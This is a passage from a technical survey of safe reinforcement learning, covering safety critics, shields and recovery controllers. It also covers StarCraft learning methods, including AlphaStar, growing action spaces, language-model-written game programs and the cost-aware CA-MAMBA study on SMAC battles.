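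The guarantee that Vignola and colleagues prove allows for such gaps. It covers only policies that can be changed gradually into one of the initial safe policies while every policy along the way stays below the cost limit by a set margin. The algorithm's final policy comes within a chosen error of the best policy in this connected region. A smaller margin can sometimes join two regions. For instance, if the worst setting in the gap caused 2.9 falls, the learner could cross with a margin of 0.05 but not with one of 0.5.

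Safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a few settings by trial and error, has the same limitation. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) aims for the best choice in the reachable set, which is built by starting with one safe choice and repeatedly adding every choice that the learner can then certify as safe. *GoSafe* (2021) proves that its algorithm comes close to the best policy in its own safely reachable set, which is the best policy overall only if the set contains that policy.

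Better prior knowledge can remove the gap. If a reliable simulator shows that setting 7 is safe, the learner can start on both sides of it. Data from walking might also make a model of the robot's legs accurate enough to show that the gallop is safe, without the robot trying the settings in between. Prior knowledge therefore affects which final policies the learner can reach and how much harm it does during training.

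SOOPER's proof assumes that the baseline can take over from any state with no higher expected cost than the best policy would have. It does not require a connected path. In the example, the robot could start galloping and return to a walk whenever its predictions became too uncertain, learning a little more each time. This works only if the robot can safely stop mid-gallop. If stopping would make it fall, the baseline does not meet the assumption and the guarantee no longer applies.

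### Safety critics

Experiments with safety critics, which are networks that estimate how likely an action is to lead to failure, directly test whether avoiding risky actions during training always worsens the final policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, first trained a critic on an easier task where failures were acceptable. On the harder task, the agent considered several actions and discarded those whose estimated risk was above a threshold. If none remained, it took the least risky one.

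A critic that learns from an agent's clumsy first attempts can overestimate risk, as in the earlier bridge example, where crossing looked too risky to a beginner. Srinivasan and colleagues reduced this problem by training the critic on episodes in which it was already filtering the agent's actions.

They tested the method on Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 m/s and now had to reach 0.4 m/s. With the critic, it fell about 5% of the time during learning, about a third as often as an unconstrained learner. The robot with the critic also learned faster and more steadily, and ended with the better policy. The unconstrained learner's performance repeatedly dropped when it tried unsafe behaviour, because each fall ended the episode and the chance to earn more reward.

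The result was different when a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a cube. The agent with the critic dropped the cube least often, but the unconstrained learner reached a higher final score. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the safer policy as overly cautious. The critic had been trained on smaller turns, so it was likely to rate the movements needed for larger turns as risky.

In a third task, an agent could cross a narrow bridge between lava pits or take a long detour. It took the detour with a risk threshold of 5% and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 20%. An operator who finds a safe learner too slow may therefore only need to raise the threshold.

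A critic's estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore trains a critic that estimates both risk and its own uncertainty. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy takes over and moves the robot to a safer position. In tests on two simulated tasks and a real robot arm plugging in a USB connector, SEVI had the highest final success and the fewest unsafe events among the methods compared. It had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than earlier methods with recovery policies. It has no formal guarantee, and it needed demonstrations of both failures and recoveries before training began.

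### Learning from interventions

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson when a safety system overrides it. If a recovery controller saves a robot from falling, a standard algorithm may credit the robot's own policy with actions it did not select. Daneshmand and colleagues correct this in SafeExplorer. When they calculate how to change the policy, they leave out the steps on which the recovery controller acted, but they still count the reward earned on those steps because the robot's earlier actions affected it.

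With this correction, SafeExplorer did better than PPO on Ant and Go1 as well as on HalfCheetah. It had 43 times fewer falls on Ant and 21 times fewer on Go1, and its final reward was at least as high as PPO's. On Ant, a more common correction that reweights the recovery controller's actions lost 40% of the reward. A faulty update may therefore cause some of the performance loss that people attribute to safety.

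On Ant, 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. Even an unreliable controller can help, since SafeExplorer still succeeded in all ten runs on Ant. But the controller stays active after training, so the final policy may not be safe without it.

### Shields

A shield is a rule, calculated before training, that blocks unsafe actions. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields for six small grid tasks in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Building a shield requires knowing which moves between states are possible but not how likely they are. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and allows only actions after which the agent can still reach its goal without entering a forbidden state.

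Over 5,000 training episodes, an algorithm called REINFORCE broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes on average without a shield and in none with one. The shield often improved learning too. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent choosing random actions crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so training included successful episodes from the beginning.

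In another task, the agent had to cross a grid while avoiding patrolling robots. The *unshielded* agent became too cautious, much as the standard agent did in Island Navigation, and learned to stay in a corner the robots could not reach. This earned it −100, while the best policy earned 991.

A task called Refuel had the opposite result when episodes were short. A rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel, and the distance it moves is uncertain. The shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might run out, so it may need several attempts to get across. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded one took the risk and often got there in under 13 steps. The difference shrank as Carr and colleagues lengthened the episodes, because the shielded rover then had time to recharge and try again.

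These experiments show that early safety does not always reduce final quality. Blocking an action lowers quality when the best policy needs that action or when the safe alternative takes longer than the episode allows. When the blocked actions would only have led to crashes, blocking them leaves the learner more time for useful experience.

More recent shields follow the same pattern. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded agents on a slippery grid with lava earned high rewards early in training with few violations. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies shields to agents that learn only from recorded data. The shielded policies were safe but earned barely more than zero when trained on little data, and they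 performed as well as unshielded ones when trained on more.

All of these shields depend on an accurate model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model during training and periodically updates the shield. In several tasks, an update temporarily lowered the agent's reward because the agent had to adapt to new restrictions. On most tasks, there were about as many violations as with a shield built from the true model.

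An operator can also remove a shield once the agent has learned from it. When Carr and colleagues switched theirs off abruptly after 1,000 of the 5,000 episodes, the agent broke the safety rule 1,867 times during training, because it had never learned to avoid the actions that the shield blocked. When they gradually phased the shield out, the agent broke the rule only 27 times, and its performance stayed close to that of an agent with a permanent shield. If a few failures are acceptable, gradual removal lets the agent try actions that an overcautious shield would always block.

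## Quick competence and final strength in StarCraft without safety costs

Losing practice games of StarCraft harms nobody, so unless the experimenter counts lost units as harm, slow learning has only two drawbacks. It uses more computing time, which even an operator who wants the final policy has to pay for, and the learner may never find a good strategy.

"Safe" here means that a policy reliably beats many kinds of opponents, rather than depending on a trick that the next opponent may be able to stop. Early competence can help a learner become strong later, because a player that always loses in the first few minutes never practises the rest of the game. But shortcuts to early competence, such as copying people or using fewer actions, may also limit how good the learner can become.

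### AlphaStar's head start from human games

AlphaStar, which reached the highest league of human StarCraft II players in 2019, began by copying people. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%. It also received a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, so it could learn many ways to play. They then continued the training on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This last step raised its win rate against Elite, the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, from 87% to 96% in games between two Protoss players. (Protoss, Terran and Zerg are the game's three races.)

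Reinforcement learning came next, using the game's reward for wins and losses. Vinyals and colleagues tested the policies from both stages in anonymous games against people on the official ranking system:

| Race | Rating after imitation | Rating after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

On average, imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of human players, and the final policies were above 99.8%. Under the rating system's model, a 568-point lead gives an 84% chance of winning. The final policies led the imitation policy by more than 2,000 points, which implies they would lose to it less than once in a thousand games.

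Much of this improvement came in the first 27 days of reinforcement learning, which brought AlphaStar into the top 0.5% of players. Another 17 days brought it into the top 0.15%. The rating at 27 days may be too low, because it was still rising when people began to recognise the account and Vinyals and colleagues had to stop the test.

AlphaStar's twelve agents trained together for 44 days, each using 32 of Google's specialised TPU chips. Each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, or about 190 billion in total. It used every step twice, and each step covered about 0.37 seconds of the game, so each agent played for roughly 1,100 years of game time.

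### Why imitation also improved exploration

Human games also helped AlphaStar find strategies it would probably have missed. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that fights well with ground units but uses air units badly when it first builds them. It wins less often with air units, so it has little reason to keep trying them. This is the same problem as the narrow bridge, which looks too dangerous to a beginner.

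Suppose a good air strategy requires 20 particular choices in a row. An agent that makes each choice 5% of the time completes the sequence about once in 10²⁶ games. An agent that has learned from people to make each choice 80% of the time completes it about once in 87 games, which is often enough to practise it.

Reinforcement learning can undo this advantage by making the agent abandon any strategy that is currently losing. Throughout training, Vinyals and colleagues therefore penalised AlphaStar when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In some games, they also gave the agent a summary of the strategy used in a human game and rewarded it for following that strategy.

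The tests of these uses of human data were all Protoss against Protoss on one map. On their rating scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the built-in Very Easy opponent 418 and the built-in Elite opponent 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
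| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar ended up weaker than the very easy opponent. When it started from imitation of human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points, and a penalty for departing from human play during this training added another 380. Imitation gave AlphaStar its early competence, but the penalty contributed much more to its final strength.

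These runs lasted 10 billion steps, roughly a twentieth of the full training, so an agent without human data might still become strong, though the runs show that it would need far more practice.

An agent penalized for departing from human play might stay at a human level. AlphaStar became much stronger than most of the players it had copied, but only its Protoss rating exceeded 6,200, the minimum rating for the winning games used in the last stage of imitation. The experiments do not show whether the penalty limited the agents for the other two races or they needed more training.

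### Opponents that look for weaknesses

An agent that practises only against its current self may forget how to beat older strategies. It can also cycle, learning a strategy that beats its last one but loses to the one before that. Vinyals and colleagues therefore built a league of opponents that included saved copies of earlier agents. Their main agents played 35% of their games against themselves, 50% against past players, and most of the rest against opponents they had forgotten how to beat.

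The agent played more often against past players it tended to lose to. If x is the agent's chance of beating a past player, that player's share of the games is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where p controls how strongly the league favours difficult opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It plays 1% of these games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third.

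In the one-map test, self-play alone produced a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from mixing self-play with past opponents. But it was much less reliable, which the ratings alone don't show. Its win rate against whichever earlier version was hardest to beat averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for the mixture.

The league also contained agents called exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. Vinyals and colleagues periodically reset many of them to the imitation policy, discarding what they had learned so that they would look for new weaknesses. Adding exploiters that targeted the main agents raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding others that targeted the whole league raised it to 1,824. The exploiters did not need to be strong all-round players to make the main agents stronger.

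AlphaStar's human opponents did not know they were playing it, so they could not study its habits and try again. Its ratings therefore measure how well it played against people who had not prepared for it, and it might have been less reliable against someone who had.

### From intermediate rewards to wins

When no human games are available, a designer can reward a new agent for steps that usually lead to a win, such as gathering resources or attacking. However, the agent may collect these rewards without learning to win. This happened with most of the 2017 StarCraft agents trained on a running score.

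*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses intermediate rewards early in training but removes their influence later. Its experiments are in MicroRTS, a research game much simpler than StarCraft. Two sides on a small grid use workers to gather resources and construct buildings, then train soldiers to fight each other.

The method trains two agents. A helper learns from the intermediate rewards, while the main agent learns only from wins and losses. At first, the helper chooses 95% of the actions in the main agent's games, so the main agent's training data includes competent play and some wins. The helper's share then falls, and the main agent chooses more of the actions. Because the main agent's objective never includes the intermediate rewards, training doesn't encourage it to keep collecting them when they don't help it win.

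The hardest test was a full game against an opponent that acted at random. A win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. An agent that learned only from wins and losses averaged −0.07, and one that learned from intermediate rewards averaged 0.08. The best version with a helper averaged 0.52, the score an agent would get by winning 76% of its games and losing the rest. This was a large improvement but still a modest result against a random opponent.

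The main agent's performance dipped when the helper began to withdraw, and recovered later. Withdrawing the helper on a short schedule failed on the hard task, much as abruptly removing a shield did in Carr and colleagues' experiments.

### A set of actions that grows

A learner can also become competent quickly if it has fewer actions to choose from. In *Growing Action Spaces*, Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) tested this in battles from the original StarCraft with 50 to 100 units on each side. Each unit can stop, or move or attack in any of eight directions, which gives it 17 possible orders. Eighty Marines therefore have about 10⁹⁸ possible combinations of orders.

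If all 80 Marines must follow the same order, there are only 17 options, so even random choices send the whole army towards the enemy fairly often. But a single group cannot surround an opponent or attack from two sides, which limits the final policy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the army into two groups later in training, which allows 289 combinations of orders, and then into four, which allows 83,521.

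The learner controls one group for the first 5,000 updates to its network, then shifts gradually to two groups over the next 10,000 updates and to four over another 10,000. Partway through the shift from two to four, for instance, it might use two groups in 90% of battles and four in the other 10%.

Early battles remain useful after the army splits, because a battle in which everyone followed one order is also a valid example of four groups that all received the same order. The algorithm uses it to train its value estimates for one, two and four groups. It also builds each finer estimate from a coarser one:

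value of an order for a small group = value of that order for the larger group + a learned correction

A learner that has just split its army therefore doesn't have to start again, because it already has rough estimates of each order's value. It only has to learn when to give the two halves different orders.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in five kinds of battle, with five training runs for each. In two kinds of battle, the enemy had five more Marines than the learner. In a third kind, 95 Zerglings (small melee units) attacked 50 Marines. The enemy had a defensive advantage because it held its position until the learner's army came within range.

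The results closely match the two learning curves at the start of the 8m example. With one group throughout, the learner improved quickly but levelled off at a relatively low win rate. With four groups from the start, it struggled to discover useful tactics, especially when outnumbered. Growing the set of actions during training worked better than either approach, and the final policies spread the army into a curve around the enemy so that more units could fire at once.

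When Farquhar and colleagues stopped sharing early battles across the levels, performance fell in every kind of battle, slightly in some and considerably in others. Learning the finer values separately lowered it even more. Starting with a restriction is therefore not enough, and the learner also has to carry over what it learned under that restriction.

They also tried the method in two simple control tasks, where the agent received a small penalty for using force and a larger one for missing its goal. When the agent had the full set of actions from the start, it almost never found the goal and learned to use less force instead. Exploring for four times as long did not help. When the set of actions grew during training, the agent found the goal early using strong forces and later learned to reach it with less force.

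The method still limits the final policy because it controls four groups rather than 80 independent Marines. Allowing eight or more groups slightly lowered final performance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that their network could not represent such small groups well.

### Trying strategies in training and fixing them afterwards

Once practice is harmless, a learner can experiment freely during training and stop experimenting when its results count. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a MicroRTS system built on this principle. A strategist chooses commands for the economy, the type of army, its posture and the workers, from 192 possible combinations. An executor, a neural network trained with PPO, turns the commands into actions for each unit.

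During training, the strategist uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random win rate for each combination based on its record. Among combinations whose draws are within 0.05 of the highest, the strategist picks the one it has used least. If one combination has won 60 of 100 games and another 2 of 4, the second gets the higher draw about 35% of the time, ignoring the system's other adjustments. For evaluation, the strategist stops sampling and uses the averages, so it would choose the first.

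Sampling suits practice in which mistakes do no harm, because only simple regret matters. Leenders and colleagues went further and used generated schedules of commands, without using the strategist, for the first 40% of training. At the end, 40% of games still used these schedules, so the executor kept training on strategies that the strategist rated poorly.

This system and an ordinary PPO agent each trained for 240 million steps against the same practice opponents. The table gives their win rates, excluding draws, against the four strongest of twelve test opponents. The last column gives the win rates of the same executor with one fixed set of commands, chosen separately for each opponent.

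| Opponent | Met in training | Ordinary PPO | Strategist and executor | Fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | No | 1% | 34% | 47% |
| TMA | Yes | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| agent_sota | Yes | 61% | 93% | 90% |
| obiBotKenobi | No | 55% | 97% | 100% |

The ordinary agent played unreliably. It beat TMA, the winner of the 2024 MicroRTS competition, in all 100 games, nearly always by sending workers to destroy TMA's buildings early. Those games followed only six different courses. The same kind of attack lost 98 of 100 games against RAISocketAI, the 2023 winner, a weakness that testing against TMA alone would not have revealed.

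The strategist and executor did better against unfamiliar opponents, which Leenders and colleagues attribute to training the executor on many different commands. Choosing strategies during the game does not explain the gain, because fixed commands did about as well, with no statistically significant difference against any opponent. Commands to attack or to harass the enemy with workers had no measurable effect on what the executor did, even though it met its training targets for following them.

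Each method had only one training run, so the difference could partly be luck. The system also kept intermediate rewards throughout training, unlike *Action Guidance*. A win earns 10 points and each gathering or delivery of resources earns 0.3, so 34 of these actions earn more than a win before discounting. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in their StarCraft battles by giving 8 points for a win and at most 5 for damage and kills combined.

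### Programs written by language models

Some recent StarCraft II programs are developed without reinforcement learning on the game. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) gave AI coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to the game and an empty file. Each agent wrote a program, tested it in practice games and revised it until the agent decided to stop. Each finished program then played 16 games on unfamiliar maps without help from the agent.

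Against the built-in Elite opponent, programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, and those by its successor, Fable 5, won 59% of their games on average. Three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 of their 16 games against Elite. The three programs Astra wrote for the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats, won 16, 5 and 12 games, while Fable 5's programs won none against that opponent.

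These agents needed very little practice. Within an hour, GPT-6 Astra's programs for Elite were winning an average of 14.3 of 16 games. The agents had a head start because the models already knew how to program and had broad general knowledge. AlphaStar got its head start from human games.

Quick success against an easier opponent did not carry over to a harder one. GPT-6 Astra's programs for Elite won at most one of six games at the hardest level, while its best program for the hardest level won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. Practising against the hardest opponent therefore gave a capable agent a much more reliable player, but Fable 5 gained nothing from the same challenge.

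Progress was also uneven. One of Fable 5's programs for Elite fell from 12 wins to none during development and ended with 13, so stopping early could have left Fable 5 with a program that won no games. After 12 minutes, one GPT-6 Astra session had a program that could win all 16 games, but after more work it finished with one that won 12. The agents never saw these test results and ran few full games of their own. Fable 5 typically tested its finished StarCraft program in only two new full-length games. An operator could choose the final program more reliably by running more practice games.

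### Language models that play directly

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has language-model agents play StarCraft without writing a program first. A fast model called JEV picks from a list of possible actions up to once a second, and GPT-6 Astra updates the overall plan about once a minute. Neither model received extra training on StarCraft.

JEV alone failed to beat an opponent at the second-easiest level within 20 minutes. It never built a second base, which would have increased its income. The option to build one appeared only when JEV had enough minerals to pay for it, and JEV kept spending them on cheaper things. Here too, a series of reasonable short-term choices prevented a better long-term result. With GPT-6, the plan could reserve minerals for the base and hide lower-priority purchases until the system had saved enough.

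The combined system won all four of its games against the three strongest opponents that do not cheat, including two against Elite. It lost its only game against an opponent that could see the whole map. The model calls cost about $3.71 for each of the four wins. Four wins are too few to estimate a win rate. Ma and colleagues also improved the list of actions and how the system carried them out, so planning may not account for the whole improvement over JEV alone.

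Neither these games nor Huang and Xiao's show how the new agents would rate against human players, as AlphaStar was rated. An agent can beat Elite and still be much weaker than AlphaStar, whose imitation policy already beat Elite in 96% of Protoss games but was rated about 2,350 points below the final policies. The hardest built-in opponent is a tougher test, but only games against ranked people would show how GPT-6 Astra's programs compare with AlphaStar.

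Success in the full game also did not carry over to small battles. On 35 maps from a harder version of SMAC, Ma and colleagues' combined system destroyed 38% of enemy units on average, compared with 17% for JEV alone, but the combined system won only 7 of 105 battles. Each unit chose its own action from a shared plan, but nothing stopped several units from wasting shots on an enemy that was already about to die.

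## StarCraft battles in which lost units count as a cost

In most StarCraft experiments, a lost unit matters only because it makes winning harder. Shmueli and Shperberg count lost units separately in a study from October 2026. They follow three learners through the small SMAC battles and report their wins and losses at several points in training. Their own method, CA-MAMBA (Cost-Aware MAMBA), learns a simulator of the battle and practices mostly in it.

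### A cost that hiding does not reduce

SMAC has no standard cost for casualties, so Shmueli and Shperberg designed one. A battle costs the number of allied units that die, plus the number still alive if any enemy remains at the end. For eight Marines on 8m, this gives:

| Outcome | Dead | Survivors that count | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, two Marines die | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Defeat, all die | 8 | 0 | 8 |
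| Time runs out after three have died | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Time runs out and nobody has fought | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If survivors did not add to the cost, a learner could meet any limit by hiding until time ran out. Survivors add nothing if a Marine dies on the last step, but a policy could rarely exploit this exception.

Meeting a limit on this cost therefore also requires winning. Ignoring the exception, a battle on 8m has a cost of 8 if it is not won, and otherwise a cost equal to the number of Marines lost. Keeping the average cost to 4 requires winning at least half the battles, even if no Marine dies in any victory, and a limit of 0 requires winning every battle without a loss. An untrained army starts at the maximum cost, so a low cost in these experiments is mostly a sign of skill.

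### Practice inside a learned simulator

CA-MAMBA extends MAMBA, which Egorov and Shpilman (2022) introduced in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* to reduce the amount of real experience a team needs. MAMBA learns to predict what will happen next from what the agents see and do, then trains their policies on the sequences it predicts. On SMAC, it needed up to ten times fewer interactions (steps in which every agent acts) than methods that train without such predictions. MAMBA predicts reward but not cost, so it can't train a policy to avoid losses that the reward doesn't count.

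Shmueli and Shperberg added a prediction of each agent's cost. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The agents fight a battle in StarCraft. The algorithm stores it and adds up its cost.
2. The simulator trains on stored sequences of 20 steps, learning to predict observations, rewards and costs.
3. Starting from stored situations, the agents act for 14 steps inside the simulator. Separate networks estimate the reward and cost that would follow.
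4. The algorithm makes actions more likely if they bring more reward than expected, after subtracting the price of any extra cost.
5. It updates the price, which is a Lagrange multiplier, using the cost of the real battle.

Steps 3 to 5 run four times after each real battle, with new imagined sequences each time. This lets the policy learn a lot from each battle.

The simulator has to account for the whole team. Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *MA-JEPA* that whether an enemy survives the next step depends on how many Marines shoot at it. Each agent in CA-MAMBA therefore receives messages about its teammates' previous actions and their summaries of the battle. The agents also use these messages in real battles, whereas the rules that Samvelyan and colleagues proposed for SMAC require each agent in a test battle to rely on its own observations and actions. Shmueli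 and Shperberg tested the effect of removing the messages only on simulated robots, not in StarCraft. Reward hardly changed on one robot but fell from 2,527 to 982 on another, so some of CA-MAMBA's success in StarCraft may depend on communication.

Errors in a learned simulator can build up from step to step, and Kaplowitz and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit wrong predictions. The simulator underestimated cost in 17 of the 18 runs where Shmueli and Shperberg could check. On 8m, it predicted a cost of 0.73 over 14 steps, when the real figure was about 1.08. They therefore set the penalty on cost from real battles, because a penalty based on predicted cost would stop rising too soon.

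However, costs measured in real battles can't correct every error in the simulator. Suppose a safe action has no reward and no cost, a dangerous one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the simulator predicts no cost for either. The policy will choose the dangerous action no matter how large the weight on cost is, because that weight multiplies a predicted cost of zero. Real battles will keep raising the weight without changing the policy. Shmueli and Shperberg have not measured how often their simulator correctly predicts the steps on which a StarCraft unit dies.

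### The two baselines

The study compares CA-MAMBA with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms that have no simulator. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) introduced both in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, which extended single-agent methods to teams.

MACPO is the team version of CPO. The agents update their policies one after another in random order. Each agent looks for a small policy change that raises the team's reward, given the changes its teammates have just made, while keeping its own estimated cost within the limit. If a policy breaks the limit, MACPO can take a recovery step, as CPO does.

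Gu and colleagues prove that an exact version of this procedure improves reward and stays within the limit at every update. The practical algorithm only approximates it, and the guarantee can't hold from the start in StarCraft, where an untrained army already exceeds every limit. Shmueli and Shperberg also had to adapt MACPO to SMAC's discrete actions, so its results there may understate how well the algorithm can perform.

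MAPPO-Lagrangian is the multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes cost with a learned weight. In Gu and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, MACPO reduced cost more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally got more reward.

### How the ranking changes with the budget

Shmueli and Shperberg compared the three algorithms on twelve maps with two cost limits each, making 24 configurations. After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both baselines on 23 configurations and a higher win rate on 22. On eleven of the twelve maps, neither baseline was winning any battles yet.

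MAPPO-Lagrangian caught up with more training. After a million interactions, it was still worse than CA-MAMBA had been at 100,000 on cost in 14 configurations and on win rate in 13. After five million, 50 times CA-MAMBA's budget, it was better on both measures in 18. The table shows four maps with a limit of zero. Each cell gives the win rate and the average cost.

| Map | CA-MAMBA, 100,000 | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 100,000 | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1 million | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 5 million |
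|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 95%, 2.05 | 0%, 8.00 | 61%, 5.67 | 100%, 0.90 |
| MMM | 60%, 6.77 | 0%, 10.00 | 0%, 10.11 | 99%, 0.97 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 96%, 0.95 | 0%, 3.00 | 0%, 3.02 | 100%, 0.01 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 23%, 2.64 | 0%, 3.00 | 0%, 3.01 | 0%, 3.00 |

(MMM has ten allied units. The costs slightly above the maximum come from how MAPPO-Lagrangian's software logs them.)

On 3s_vs_3z, three ranged Stalkers fight three melee Zealots. MAPPO-Lagrangian was still losing every battle after a million interactions, but by five million it won essentially every battle and lost about one Stalker per hundred. On 3s_vs_4z, which adds one Zealot, it was still losing every battle at five million. A learner that starts badly may therefore need more training, or it may never succeed, and nobody could have told which from its results at a million interactions.

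To measure how much experience CA-MAMBA saves, Shmueli and Shperberg looked for the first checkpoint at which MAPPO-Lagrangian matched CA-MAMBA's cost and win rate. The median was 20 times CA-MAMBA's budget, but they checked only at 5, 10, 20 and 50 times, so the true median is above 10 and at most 20. In five configurations, MAPPO-Lagrangian still had not matched CA-MAMBA at 50 times the budget.

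MACPO improved much less. At five million interactions, it still had no wins in 16 configurations, and its results depended heavily on the cost limit. On 3m, a battle between two groups of three Marines, it lost every battle under a limit of 0 but won every battle under a limit of 1, so the stricter limit led to a higher cost (3.00 versus 0.27). Three other maps showed the same pattern. MACPO's recovery steps may be responsible. Under a limit of 0, losing even one unit puts the policy over the limit. Recovery steps then follow the cost and ignore the reward for damaging enemies, but the cost provides little guidance early in training because a narrow defeat has the same cost as a rout.

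### Quick learning without caution

MAPPO-Lagrangian loses nearly all its units early in training, but on most maps it ends up with a better policy than CA-MAMBA had at 100,000 interactions.

CA-MAMBA is less like the cautious learner. It does better early on because it learns to fight faster. The cautious learner levels off, but CA-MAMBA's policy may not have been close to its best when Shmueli and Shperberg stopped its main StarCraft runs at 100,000 interactions. MAPPO-Lagrangian beats CA-MAMBA when it has 50 times the experience, but the results don't show which would win if both had five million interactions.

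Other learned simulators also speed up learning on SMAC without accounting for cost. Kaplowitz and colleagues beat the strongest method without a simulator on seven of eight maps with the same amount of experience. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports higher win rates than MAMBA across twelve maps with very little experience. CA-MAMBA's head start therefore probably comes mainly from the simulator, and a better simulator might further shorten the early period in which it loses many units.

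Shmueli and Shperberg do not report the total cost of training in StarCraft, but the weight their method puts on cost allows an estimate. When the cost limit is zero, this weight never falls, and each battle raises it by 0.00004 times the battle's cost. On 8m the weight rose from almost zero to 0.54, so the total cost was about 0.54/0.00004 = 13,500. At about 33 steps per battle, training took roughly 3,000 battles, with an average cost of 4.5. That is more than twice the final average of 2.05, so the final figures leave out most of the losses. The same calculation gives a total of about 12,500 on MMM and 600 on 2m_vs_1z, an easy map with two Marines.

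MAPPO-Lagrangian's training cost on 8m was probably much higher than CA-MAMBA's. If its battles were about as long and its average cost never fell below the 5.67 it had at a million interactions, its total cost by then was at least 170,000 over about 30,000 battles. If CA-MAMBA's final policy had been used for the rest of those 30,000 battles, CA-MAMBA's total would have been only about 69,000. The average cost of MAPPO-Lagrangian's policy at five million interactions is 1.15 lower per battle than that of CA-MAMBA's final policy. Even if that better policy had been available right after the first million interactions, it would have taken nearly 90,000 more battles to make up the difference.

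This would be a strong argument for CA-MAMBA if the operator cared about each Marine. But simulated deaths harm nobody, so computing time matters more, and CA-MAMBA's advantage there is much smaller. Its 100,000 interactions on 8m took about 16 hours because it trains both the simulator and the policy after every battle. MAPPO-Lagrangian took about 6 hours for a million interactions and 33 hours for five million. An operator who cared only about the final policy could get a better one from MAPPO-Lagrangian by waiting about twice as long.

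### What happens when the price of cost changes

CA-MAMBA's low cost might come entirely from its faster learning. To test what the cost penalty contributes, Shmueli and Shperberg trained it on the 8m map under several rules for setting the penalty, with three runs for each rule.

For every imagined action, the algorithm estimates how much more reward and cost the action brings than expected. It then rescales both estimates so that typical differences in reward and in cost are equally large. A cost weight of 1 therefore makes cost count as much as reward, and doesn't mean that each lost Marine subtracts one reward point.

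| Pricing rule | Price at the end | Cost | Win rate | Marines lost per win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% | 3.7 |
| Learned from imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% | 2.2 |
| Learned from real cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% | 1.7 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% | 1.6 |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% | none won |
| PID controller | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% | none won |

(The last column is an estimate that assigns a cost of 8 to every battle the army did not win.)

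Raising the weight on the cost from 0 to 1 cut the cost by two-thirds and raised the win rate. The agents also lost fewer than half as many Marines per victory. Part of the reason is that the standard SMAC reward reflects a Marine's death only later, when the Marine can't shoot, whereas the cost counts it immediately. The cost also increases with every battle the agents don't win, so giving it weight adds to their incentive to win.

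Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) used allied deaths in a similar way in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*. They argue that an army can't win if it has too few units left to fight, so deaths can guide a learner before it can predict rewards well. Their algorithm estimates upcoming deaths from each situation and adds a penalty when this estimate doesn't fall fast enough during the battle. The penalty improved win rates on hard maps and made a marginal difference on easy ones. When they varied its weight on two maps, giving deaths and reward equal weight worked best in most cases, which agrees with the earlier result for a weight of 1. They also warn that aiming for no casualties may reduce the return when winning requires some.

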